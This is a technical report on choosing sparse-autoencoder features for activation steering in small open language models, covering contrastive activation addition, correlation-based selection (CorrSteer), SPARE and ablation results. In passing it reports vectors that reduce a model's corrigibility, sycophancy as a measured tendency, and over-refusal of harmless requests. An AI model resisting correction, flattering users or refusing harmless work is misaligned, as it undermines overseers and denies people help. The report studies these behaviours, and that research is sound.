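# Choosing features for activation steering: correlation with behaviour, contrast sets, and one layer or several

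## How steering works and what a feature is

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. A researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations, which can make the model refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, or keep to an answer format it would otherwise have broken. Much recent work builds these vectors from features. A feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned from the model's activations.

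A small model with 26 layers and a dictionary of 16,384 features per layer has about 426,000 features to choose from. Anyone steering with them must decide which features to use and at how many layers, and needs evidence that the chosen features work. The usual approach is to score every feature statistically and take the highest-ranked ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) give a reason to doubt this approach in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. When they replaced part of a top-ranked set with features drawn at random from further down the list, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) rank features by how closely their activation correlates with the correctness of the model's own answers, then test the selected features by steering with them.

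### The residual stream and the steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token position and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

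Steering is possible because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out, anything a researcher adds to the stream at one layer therefore carries forward to every later layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. A single attention or MLP block typically supplies only a small fraction of what the stream contains, so a large error in one block's output does limited damage, while a large error in the stream itself significantly harms the model's predictions. Careless steering can cause the same harm because it changes the stream directly.

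The steering equation is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets how much of v to add. Later layers receive h′ in place of h. The model's weights don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original model. A negative α moves the stream in the opposite direction. If v has length 1, the stream moves a distance of |α|.

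For example, suppose the stream has only four numbers, h = (2, −1, 0, 3), and the steering vector is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. With α = 5, steering adds αv = (3, 0, 4, 0) to h, giving h′ = (5, −1, 4, 3). The stream's component along v rises by 5, from 1.2 to 6.2.

Now suppose this is the last layer and the vocabulary has two words. The model scores "Sure" as the first number minus half of the third, and "Sorry" as half of the first number plus the third. Before steering, "Sure" scores 2 and "Sorry" scores 1, so the probability of "Sorry" is about 27%. After steering, the scores are 3 and 6.5, and the probability of "Sorry" is about 97%. In a real model, the addition usually happens many layers earlier. Researchers can't tell from v alone how the later layers will process the altered vector, so they have to run the steered model to find out what v does.

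Addition is the most common steering operation, but there are others. Directional ablation removes whatever component the stream already has along a direction (the 1.2 in the toy example). *Angular Steering* (2025) discusses both and proposes rotating the activation instead.

All of these operations assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving further along the direction strengthens the concept. This assumption has a good deal of support but also has known exceptions. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the exceptions in *Llama Scope* but still regard the assumption as a useful framework.

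### What a sparse autoencoder does

The numbers in a residual stream rarely mean anything by themselves. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than the stream has dimensions, so it has to store them as overlapping directions, and each number helps represent many concepts. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this overlap.

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes a vector h from the model and computes a long list of activations, one per feature:

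f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are weights that the SAE learns, and σ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero and leaves none of them negative. This list is the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from it:

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is the decoder direction of one feature, and b_dec is a learned constant. The SAE is trained to make ĥ close to h while using few active features. In the SAEs of Lieberum et al., for example, the training loss is the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the number of active features. Their σ is JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. He et al. instead keep only the K strongest features during training, then replace this rule with a threshold afterwards.

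The number of features, M, is much larger than the number of dimensions in the stream, while the number active on any one token is typically much smaller. The SAE therefore describes each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call these entries "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that the model itself may use. This report uses the more common word "feature" for the SAE's entries, but the distinction still matters. An SAE's feature is a direction that helped to rebuild activations, and a label such as "refusal" is an interpretation that someone gave it afterwards. When Lieberum and colleagues released their SAEs, there was no agreed measure of the quality of an SAE or its features.

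A single decoder direction can serve as a steering vector because the decoder equation is a sum in which feature i contributes its activation times its direction, dᵢ. If that activation rose by c and the others stayed the same, the rebuilt vector would move by c times dᵢ. A researcher can make the same move directly by adding c times dᵢ to the residual stream, which is the steering equation with v = dᵢ and α = c. To steer with several features at one layer, the researcher adds up their scaled directions.

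Steering needs only the finished vector, so the SAE does not have to run during steering, and Cho and colleagues report an added overhead of under 0.1%. Adding the vector directly to h also keeps the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas replacing h with an edited ĥ would lose it.

Lieberum and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1 during training, and He and colleagues rescale theirs to length 1 afterwards. The activation alone then gives the feature's strength. The coefficient in the steering equation is therefore on the same scale as the feature's activations, so a researcher can compare a proposed coefficient with how strongly the feature activates in ordinary text.

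A feature can reliably indicate that something is present in the text and still work poorly for changing what the model writes. When there are more feature directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so pushing the residual stream along one also moves it along others that overlap with it. SAE training of this kind also rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which measures how amplifying a direction affects the model's output.

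### Four choices in every method

Every steering method requires a choice of vector direction, strength, layer and token position. Published methods differ on all four, so results from two papers are hard to compare unless both report all four.

The direction can come straight from the model's activations. Contrastive activation addition, for instance, takes the average difference in activations between paired examples. The direction can also come from an SAE, as one decoder direction or a sum of several.

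A steering coefficient that has a mild effect at one layer may be far too strong at another. Lieberum and colleagues note that the typical size of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer. Cho and colleagues therefore set each feature's coefficient to that feature's average activation on the samples where the model answered correctly. Many other methods require tuning the coefficient α by hand.

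A vector added at an early layer has more layers left to act on, but the behaviour may not yet be readable in the stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) balances the two by adding its vector at layer 40, halfway through the network and in the middle of the range where a simple classifier reading the activations was most accurate. CorrSteer can add a vector at every layer except the first, which Cho and colleagues leave out because they found that its correlations were mostly spurious.

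The token positions where a vector is added determine how long it influences the output. Adding it at a single position, such as the one just before the answer, is enough when the answer is one letter. For longer answers, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that steering at successive positions lets the intervention affect predictions throughout the response. Cho and colleagues steer only from the last token of the prompt onward, because the model uses the stream at that position to produce the first token of its answer.

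A researcher who tries enough combinations of layer and strength on the test questions will eventually find, by chance, one that appears to work. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) guards against this by fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before testing the answers, and by comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. The comparison shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* builds the vector from half of its 100 items and tests it on the other half, and includes a run with α = 0 to catch differences unrelated to steering.

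### The models and benchmarks

Most of the CorrSteer results come from two models, and one or both appear in much of the related work. Gemma-2 2B, from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers, a residual stream of 2,304 numbers and about 2.6 billion parameters, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). LLaMA-3.1 8B, from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 billion parameters. Meta released it in July 2024 alongside a 405-billion-parameter version, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Both are small open models from 2024, and evidence from them may not carry over to much larger models.

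Researchers use these models because public SAEs exist for all of their layers. A method that compares features across a whole model needs SAEs for every layer, and few academic groups could afford to train them. The Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs, and producing it took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Llama Scope contains 256, covering four sites in each of the 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a newer release, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

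Both models come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests and to refuse some of them, so interpreting a refusal score depends on which version was used. Cho and colleagues describe their LLaMA model as having no safety training, which suggests it was the base version. They used both versions of Gemma but label their main results only "Gemma-2 2B". In those results, the unsteered model scores 54.44% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, while the Gemma 2 report gives 24.3% for the base version. The prompting may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that the GSM8K figures come from the instruction-tuned version.

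The table gives the benchmarks and the scoring rules that Cho and colleagues applied.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | The one token produced is the letter of the right option, out of four |
| MMLU-Pro | The same, with harder questions | The token matches the right option, out of ten |
| GSM8K | Multi-step maths word problems | The final number is right |
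| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | The answer matches the reference answer |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Use of stereotypes when the text does not settle the question | The "unknown" option |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Whether stereotypes override what the text states | The person whom the text identifies |
| HarmBench | Handling of harmful requests | A refusal |
| XSTest | Telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous | Answering the harmless ones and refusing the others |

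MMLU scoring accepts only the letter of the right option, so a model that gives the correct answer in words is marked wrong. Steering that only makes the model reply with a letter will therefore raise its score.

In one item from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old. A model that always chose "unknown" would get a perfect score on the ambiguous half and fail the other half completely, so a gain on one half means little without the result on the other.

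HarmBench and XSTest form a similar pair. A model that refused everything would score 100% on HarmBench, but XSTest is designed to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. They also wrote 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, many of which differ from the safe ones by only a few words, and judged the responses by hand. Cho and colleagues used 315 XSTest prompts, 169 of them safe, and detected refusals with a small classifier. Such a classifier detects whether the model declined, but not whether the rest of the response was coherent or useful.

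## Choosing features from contrast sets

A contrast set pairs examples that show a behaviour with matched examples that do not. Comparing a model's activations on the two groups gives a candidate steering vector, and the same comparison on SAE activations ranks the features. The comparison takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher wrote the pairs.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

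A predecessor of this method used only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer in each run, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

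In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the effect of a steering vector for weddings depended on the layer. The vector worked even at the first layer, became more effective up to layer 6 and then weakened. At the best layer, over 90% of the completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

A vector from one pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including unintended ones. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they also appear in different phrases and contexts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), became the standard baseline for later work.

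Each of their pairs starts from a multiple-choice question with two options, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A consents and option B does not. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the positive example is the question followed by "A", and the negative example is the same question followed by "B". The model reads both, and the researcher records the residual stream at the position of the letter. The steering vector for layer L is the average difference over N pairs:

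v_L = (1/N) Σᵢ [a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here pᵢ is the question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the two answer letters, and a_L is the activation at layer L. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so whatever the model represents about the question alone cancels out, leaving the effect of the letter and of whatever the model infers from it. To check that a letter carries enough meaning, Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue writing after each one, and it typically justified the option the letter stood for.

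To choose the layer, they added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which has 32 layers, the effect peaked around layer 13 for all seven behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it usually peaked at layer 14 or 15. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

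This sweep used the same held-out questions as the reported results, which favours the method somewhat, although Panickssery and colleagues used one layer for every behaviour. The sweep also used the same multiplier at every layer, and they acknowledge that a different multiplier might have favoured a different layer.

The multiple-choice results were mostly in the intended direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was an exception. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.56.

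A vector that changes a model's multiple-choice answers may have little effect on its free text. GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. The score for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38 with its vector added and fell to 0.20 with it subtracted. The refusal score stayed at about 4.6 in all three conditions, even though the refusal vector had changed the multiple-choice answers.

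### Ranking SAE features on the same pairs

CAA produces one dense vector and does not separate the part due to the behaviour from the rest. An SAE can break the difference in activations into features. The researcher runs the encoder on the activations from both halves of each pair, scores every feature, and keeps those with the best scores. The steering vector is a weighted sum of their decoder directions.

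The simplest score is the difference in mean activation. If aᵢⱼ⁺ and aᵢⱼ⁻ are the activations of feature j on the two halves of pair i, the score is:

Δaⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢⱼ⁺ − aᵢⱼ⁻)

A few extreme examples can dominate this average. A feature that activates at 200 on one positive example in a hundred gets the same score, 2, as a feature that activates at 2 on every positive example. The first feature probably tracks something peculiar to that one example.

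Counting how often a feature is active removes this problem. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; not the Llama Scope group) used this method to find features for following instructions such as "Translate the sentence to French". Each positive example contains a text and the instruction, and its paired negative example contains the text alone. A feature's score is the share of pairs in which it is active with the instruction and inactive without it. *SAIF* used 800 pairs, kept the 15 highest-scoring features, and set each feature's coefficient to its mean activation on the positive examples.

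The score ignores how strongly a feature activates, so a feature that is always active but becomes much stronger when the instruction is present scores zero. It also ignores cases where the instruction switches a feature off. A feature that switches on in 30% of pairs and off in another 30% scores 30%, although it is equally common with and without the instruction.

*SAIF* found a feature in Gemma-2 2B that activates on names of languages, the word "translated", and prepositions such as "to" and "from". Features further down the list were less closely connected to translation. The 13th promoted French words, but the 14th promoted "here" and "below", and the 15th promoted fragments of computer code.

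In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply both tests in a method called Steering Target Atoms. Their contrast set consists of questions with a safe and an unsafe answer, and they average each activation over the tokens of the answer. They keep a feature only if Δaⱼ and Δfⱼ both exceed a threshold, where Δfⱼ is the share of safe answers on which the feature fires minus the share of unsafe ones. They then weight the feature's decoder direction by Δaⱼ. Their published formula also adds the decoder's constant, b_dec, to the steering vector. This constant is unrelated to the behaviour, and subtracting one SAE reconstruction from another would cancel it.

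They compared this vector with a CAA vector of the same length. On the base version of Gemma-2 9B, the average score on two safety tests was 83.5% for Steering Target Atoms, 79.9% for CAA and 60.0% without steering. On LLaMA-3.1 8B the gap between the two methods was smaller, with 72.2% for Steering Target Atoms and 70.7% for CAA.

In these tests, selecting features with an SAE made the model safer than CAA did but did more damage to its arithmetic. Steering Target Atoms lowered GSM8K accuracy by between 2.5 and 4.6 points across the three models tested, while CAA changed it by less than one point. Wang and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but they rely on an average that combines two accuracy percentages with a fluency score of about 4 or 5, which makes the loss look smaller.

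Fisher information is another way to rank features. For any quantity θ that affects a model's predictions, it is the average of (∂ log p/∂θ)², where p is the probability the model gives to the observed text. It is large when a small change in θ changes the predictions a lot. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method for suppressing knowledge that a model should no longer use, applies Fisher information to SAE features. Its contrast set consists of text to forget and text to retain, and it selects features that affect predictions much more on the text to forget than on the text to retain.

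Feature guided activation additions, which Soo and colleagues proposed in 2025, again use the mean difference, but as a target for the steering vector. The method computes the difference in SAE activations, filters out features that fire on too much ordinary text, and keeps the strongest of the rest. It then calculates a vector that should raise those features while disturbing others as little as possible, instead of adding up their decoder directions.

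Other researchers rank features by mutual information, which belongs with the correlation methods. Liu and colleagues compared four ranking rules and found that none was best on every task and model.

### What a contrast set costs

Panickssery and colleagues computed the vector for each behaviour in about five minutes on one graphics processor. They used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour, most of them from an existing set of questions written to test AI systems for risky tendencies. No suitable set existed for hallucination and refusal, so they had GPT-4 write those questions.

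Fewer pairs may be enough. Wang and colleagues found that performance improved as the set grew from 4 to 128 examples and then levelled off. With four examples, the base version of Gemma-2 9B withstood 74.6% of attacks in one safety test, up from 62.3%.

The more demanding requirement is that the behaviour have a clear opposite. A researcher has to know in advance what text with and without the behaviour looks like, and write examples of both that differ in little else. This is fairly easy for refusal but harder for success at maths problems, because a solution can go wrong in many ways and no single wrong answer represents them all.

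### How the pairs can mislead

Subtraction removes only what the two halves of a pair share. In CAA, one half of each pair ends in "A" and the other in "B", and Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter. Before trusting a dataset, they checked whether the activations also separated by behaviour. This separation appeared about a third of the way through the model, often quite suddenly. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

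Randomising which letter stands for the behaviour should remove the letter from the vector. Suppose the difference for each pair is a behaviour direction b plus a letter direction g when "A" is the positive answer, and b minus g when "B" is. If a fraction p of the pairs have "A" as the positive answer, the average is:

v = b + (2p − 1)g

The letter term vanishes when p = 0.5, but when p = 0.6 a fifth of the letter direction remains in the steering vector, and the experimenter may mistake its effect for the behaviour.

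Wording causes a similar problem. When *SAIF* built a vector from one instruction sentence repeated across many texts, the vector encoded that sentence and barely worked for a paraphrase. *SAIF* therefore used six versions of each instruction, including questions and translations, and looked for features that responded to all of them. The negative examples still contain no instruction, so they are shorter than the positive ones, and a feature that responds to any instruction could score well.

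The risk is greater when the two halves come from separate collections. In *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, Bhargav and Zhu (2025) wanted Llama-3 8B to refuse unsafe prompts and comply with safe ones. They selected SAE features by contrasting prompts from two datasets: a collection of AI-generated prompts associated with the OpenHermes model, and the European part of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. They then tried different features and steering strengths, and report that safety improved by 18.9% and utility by 11.1%.

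Improving both at once would be notable, because steering towards refusal usually risks over-refusal. But prompts from two datasets probably differ in subject, length and style as well as safety, and a feature that detects any of these differences could rank highly. The percentages are also hard to compare with other results without the starting rates and the rule for scoring an answer.

Another possible mismatch is where the activations come from. *SAIF* reads them at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. CAA and Steering Target Atoms read them from answers that the researcher supplies. None of the three reads activations while the model is writing its own answer, which is when steering has to work.

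Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested part of this concern. They built CAA vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which included the answer letter and some of which ended just before it. In the prompts without a letter, instructions or examples encouraged the behaviour in one half of each pair and discouraged it in the other. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), yet all seven types worked about equally well on average. The whole answer in these tests was one letter, so the two positions where activations were read were only one token apart. The result is therefore weak evidence about longer answers, where the model's state can change a lot between the prompt and the conclusion.

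### How much the effect of one vector varies

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages over many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs and found that the averages hid many failures. They tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5 14B Chat. For each input, they measured the model's score for the positive answer minus its score for the negative one at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. The input's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these differences. For example, if the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

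Every dataset contained some inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs had one. Some behaviours barely responded to steering.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised the answer letters and the words "Yes" and "No", yet the model was still easier to steer when the positive answer had a particular letter or word. The letter that made steering easier differed between datasets. These format effects explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Balancing a contrast set can remove the letter from the average difference, but it does not ensure that the vector works equally well for both letters.

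Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions. Vectors that worked well in the original setting generally still worked, but less reliably. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to produce behaviour it does not already show.

Braun and colleagues repeated the central finding in 2025 with 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was stronger and failed less often on datasets where the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When the differences were scattered, their average represented few of the pairs well. Researchers can check how closely the differences align before steering, using only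 the activations already recorded for the contrast set.

Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same vector regardless of how strongly the model already shows the behaviour in a given context, so the same coefficient can produce different results.

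The layer may be part of the problem too. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) searched for the best layer for each input, using 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets and the same two models. On average, this layer was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Using it for each input raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because they picked each layer after seeing the results. They also trained a small network to choose the layer from the prompt alone, and report that it consistently did better than a fixed layer.

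The later studies support the 2024 finding and offer partial explanations for it, but they rely on the same family of multiple-choice questions and the same two older models. Their vectors also came from raw activations, so they don't show whether features selected with an SAE would be more reliable.

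## Choosing features by correlation with outcomes

Correlation selection uses a rule for marking answers instead of the written pairs of a contrast set. The model answers up to a few thousand questions, and the researcher uses the rule to label each answer right or wrong, then ranks features by how closely their activations on those answers correlate with the labels. Nobody has to write a matching wrong answer, so the method also suits tasks such as maths problems.

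### How CorrSteer scores a feature

Cho and colleagues used 4,000 questions for most tasks, 1,000 for GSM8K and 108 for HarmBench. The label y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and on HarmBench a refusal counts as correct. While the model writes its answer, CorrSteer runs the SAE encoders on the residual stream at the position that produces the next token. A 200-token answer therefore gives 200 activations for every feature but only one label. For each feature, CorrSteer keeps only the largest activation, x, a step called max-pooling.

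On MMLU and BBQ the answer is one token long, so each feature has only one activation, taken at the end of the prompt before the model has written anything. On HarmBench the answer can run to 512 tokens, and the largest activation may come from any of them. The term "generation-time activations" covers both cases, but the HarmBench activations are much harder to interpret, for reasons given at the end of this section.

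The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient between x and y, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / √[(nΣx² − (Σx)²)(nΣy² − (Σy)²)]

Here n is the number of answers. Every other term is a running total, so the program can update the totals after each batch of answers and discard the activations. Gemma-2 2B has 409,600 features in the 25 layers that CorrSteer uses. Their activations for 4,000 answers would come to about 1.6 billion numbers, while the running totals come to about 1.2 million for any number of answers. The method also needs no gradients. Cho and colleagues report that the whole pipeline, including evaluation, took about nine minutes on one graphics card.

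### A worked ranking

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and two features behave as follows.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when it fires | 2 | 20 |
| Right answers on which it fires | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Wrong answers on which it fires | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Correlation r | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Mean activation on right answers | 1.2 | 2.0 |

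For feature A, Σx = 80, Σx² = 160, Σxy = 60 and Σy = Σy² = 50, so its correlation with the outcome is (6,000 − 4,000) / √(9,600 × 2,500), or 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.23 for B. A ranks first by correlation, but B ranks first by difference in means, the simplest score for a contrast set.

The two rules give different results because correlation accounts for the spread of the activations. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r is the difference in means divided by twice the standard deviation of x. That standard deviation is about 1 for A and 4.4 for B, because B is 0 on 95 answers and 20 on the other five. If B were 200 on those five answers instead, its difference in means would be ten times larger, but its r would stay the same.

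The argument for correlation is stronger here. If a feature fires on five answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, all five will be right about 3% of the time, so in a layer with thousands of rarely firing features, dozens could match B's record by chance. Fewer than one feature in 10,000 would show a split as lopsided as A's by chance.

This protection weakens when right answers are scarce. LLaMA-3.1 8B gets only 0.43% of SimpleQA questions right. In nine of its 31 steered layers, the top feature for SimpleQA has the same correlation, 0.377, although the features' descriptions range from volcanic activity to the concept of home. If a feature fires on a single answer and that answer is right, its correlation is about 1/√k, where k is the number of right answers. For k = 7, that is 0.378, and a small correction for sample size brings it to 0.377. Each of the nine features was therefore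 probably chosen because it fired on one right answer. Steering with the full set of features left LLaMA's score at 0.43%.

### From the ranking to a steering vector

CorrSteer discards every feature whose correlation is zero or negative. For each feature it keeps, it sets the coefficient c to the mean of x over the correct answers, and adds c times the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at every position from which the model produces a token.

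The mean includes correct answers on which the feature did not fire, so the coefficient can be lower than the feature's activation when it fires. Feature A activates at either 2 or 0, and its coefficient is 1.2. Feature B's coefficient is 2.0, a tenth of its activation when it fires. In Gemma's MMLU set, the coefficients range from 0.08 at layer 5 to 36 at layer 24. With this rule, researchers don't have to search over strengths, but they assume that a typical activation is the right amount to add, which may not be true.

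Because x is the peak of a feature over a whole answer, the coefficient adds roughly that peak at every token. On GSM8K, where solutions can run to 1,024 tokens, this made the coefficients large enough to damage the answers, so Cho and colleagues made an exception to the rule and used the average over tokens for that task.

They define three variants:

- **CorrSteer-S** steers with the single most correlated feature in the whole model.
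- **CorrSteer-A** steers with the most correlated feature of every layer at once, which makes 25 features in Gemma-2 2B and 31 in LLaMA-3.1 8B.
- **CorrSteer-P** starts from the CorrSteer-A set, steers with each feature alone on held-out validation questions, and keeps the features that beat the unsteered model.

Other researchers have adopted the scoring rule. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses Pearson correlation to find features linked to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It correlates activations with a "residual correctness label" instead of a simple right-or-wrong label. It also has a global strength setting, which CorrSteer's coefficient rule was meant to make unnecessary.

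### Mutual information and SPARE

Ranking features by the model's own answers predates CorrSteer. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, studied questions that come with a passage contradicting what the model learned in training. Their method, SPARE, first lets the model answer and sorts the questions by whether it followed the passage or its memory. It then ranks features by their mutual information with that choice:

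I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero when the two are independent. If we consider only whether a feature fires, feature A in the example scores 0.12 bits and feature B scores 0.05, so A ranks above B, as it does under correlation.

Correlation and mutual information can disagree when the relationship is not linear. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on all 50 right answers, 0 on 25 of the 50 wrong answers and 2 on the other 25. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, but the correlation is zero. A method that adds a fixed vector loses little by missing this feature, because increasing its activation would help some answers and hurt others.

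Mutual information has no sign, so SPARE uses the difference in means to decide which of the two choices each feature is associated with. Cho and colleagues object that the method has to store many activations because mutual information, unlike Pearson's r, cannot be computed from running sums. The objection holds if the score depends on how strongly a feature activates, but running counts would be enough if it depends only on whether the feature fires.

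SPARE also applies its features differently. To make the model rely on memory, it subtracts the typical value of each feature associated with following the passage, or the current value if that is lower. It also raises features associated with memory to their typical values. For example, if a passage feature is typically at 3 but is at 1 on the current question, SPARE subtracts 1. If a memory feature is typically at 4 but is at 1.5, SPARE adds 2.5. It then scales the whole edit by a multiplier chosen on development data and applies it only at the last position of the prompt.

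On NQSwap, a dataset of such conflicts, SPARE raised how often Llama 3 8B gave the remembered answer from 26.6% to 47.5%. When Zhao and colleagues steered towards the passage instead, the model followed it 77.7% of the time, up from 42.7%. When they used only the additions, the model did worse than with no steering, and when they used only the subtractions, it gave neither answer. Replacing the limits with fixed amounts produced results close to those of the unsteered model.

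CorrSteer only adds features, and in fixed amounts, but Zhao and colleagues found that both of these simplifications badly hurt SPARE's performance. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. SPARE has to replace the answer the model is already more likely to give, and it can intervene at only one position. CorrSteer mostly strengthens behaviour that the model already shows on many of the questions.

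### What the ablations establish

Cho and colleagues reran Gemma-2 2B, changing one part of CorrSteer each time. The table gives the percentage correct for standard CorrSteer-A, which takes the maximum over the answer's tokens, and for three variants. These figures appear to come from a single run. Over five runs, CorrSteer-A averaged 73.75% on HarmBench, with a standard deviation of 8.84.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Maximum over answer | Mean over answer | Prompt tokens included | Subtracting negative features |
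|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.23 | 56.32 | 56.32 | 52.91 | 49.45 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 75.42 | 76.53 | 76.53 | 75.00 | 12.15 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.10 | 62.08 | 62.08 | 57.98 | 60.85 |
| HarmBench | 44.64 | 67.50 | 0.00 | 47.14 | 47.86 |
| XSTest | 86.35 | 87.30 | 53.65 | 86.35 | 86.67 |

Including the prompt tokens removed most of the benefit. The MMLU gain fell from 4.1 points to 0.7, and both BBQ scores dropped below their unsteered values. This is the best support for reading activations at the positions where the model produces its answer.

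The maximum and the mean agree on MMLU and BBQ because a one-token answer has only one activation to pool. The mean failed on longer answers. It produced no refusals on HarmBench, and its XSTest score of 53.65% is exactly 169 out of 315, the share of safe prompts in that test. The classifier seems to have detected no refusals on either benchmark. Cho and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes features that fire on only a few tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because weaker steering should leave the model near its unsteered score of 44.64%. The steering must have suppressed refusals or damaged the text so badly that the classifier no longer recognised them.

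Subtracting features with negative correlations, which are more active on wrong answers, was not a reliable way to prevent errors. Subtracting the single most negative feature had almost no effect. Subtracting one at every layer reduced accuracy on disambiguated BBQ to 12.15%, and on MMLU-Pro from 14.00% to 0.66% when the model was free to write any token. Random guessing would score about 33% on BBQ's three options and 10% on MMLU-Pro's ten, so the steered model had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

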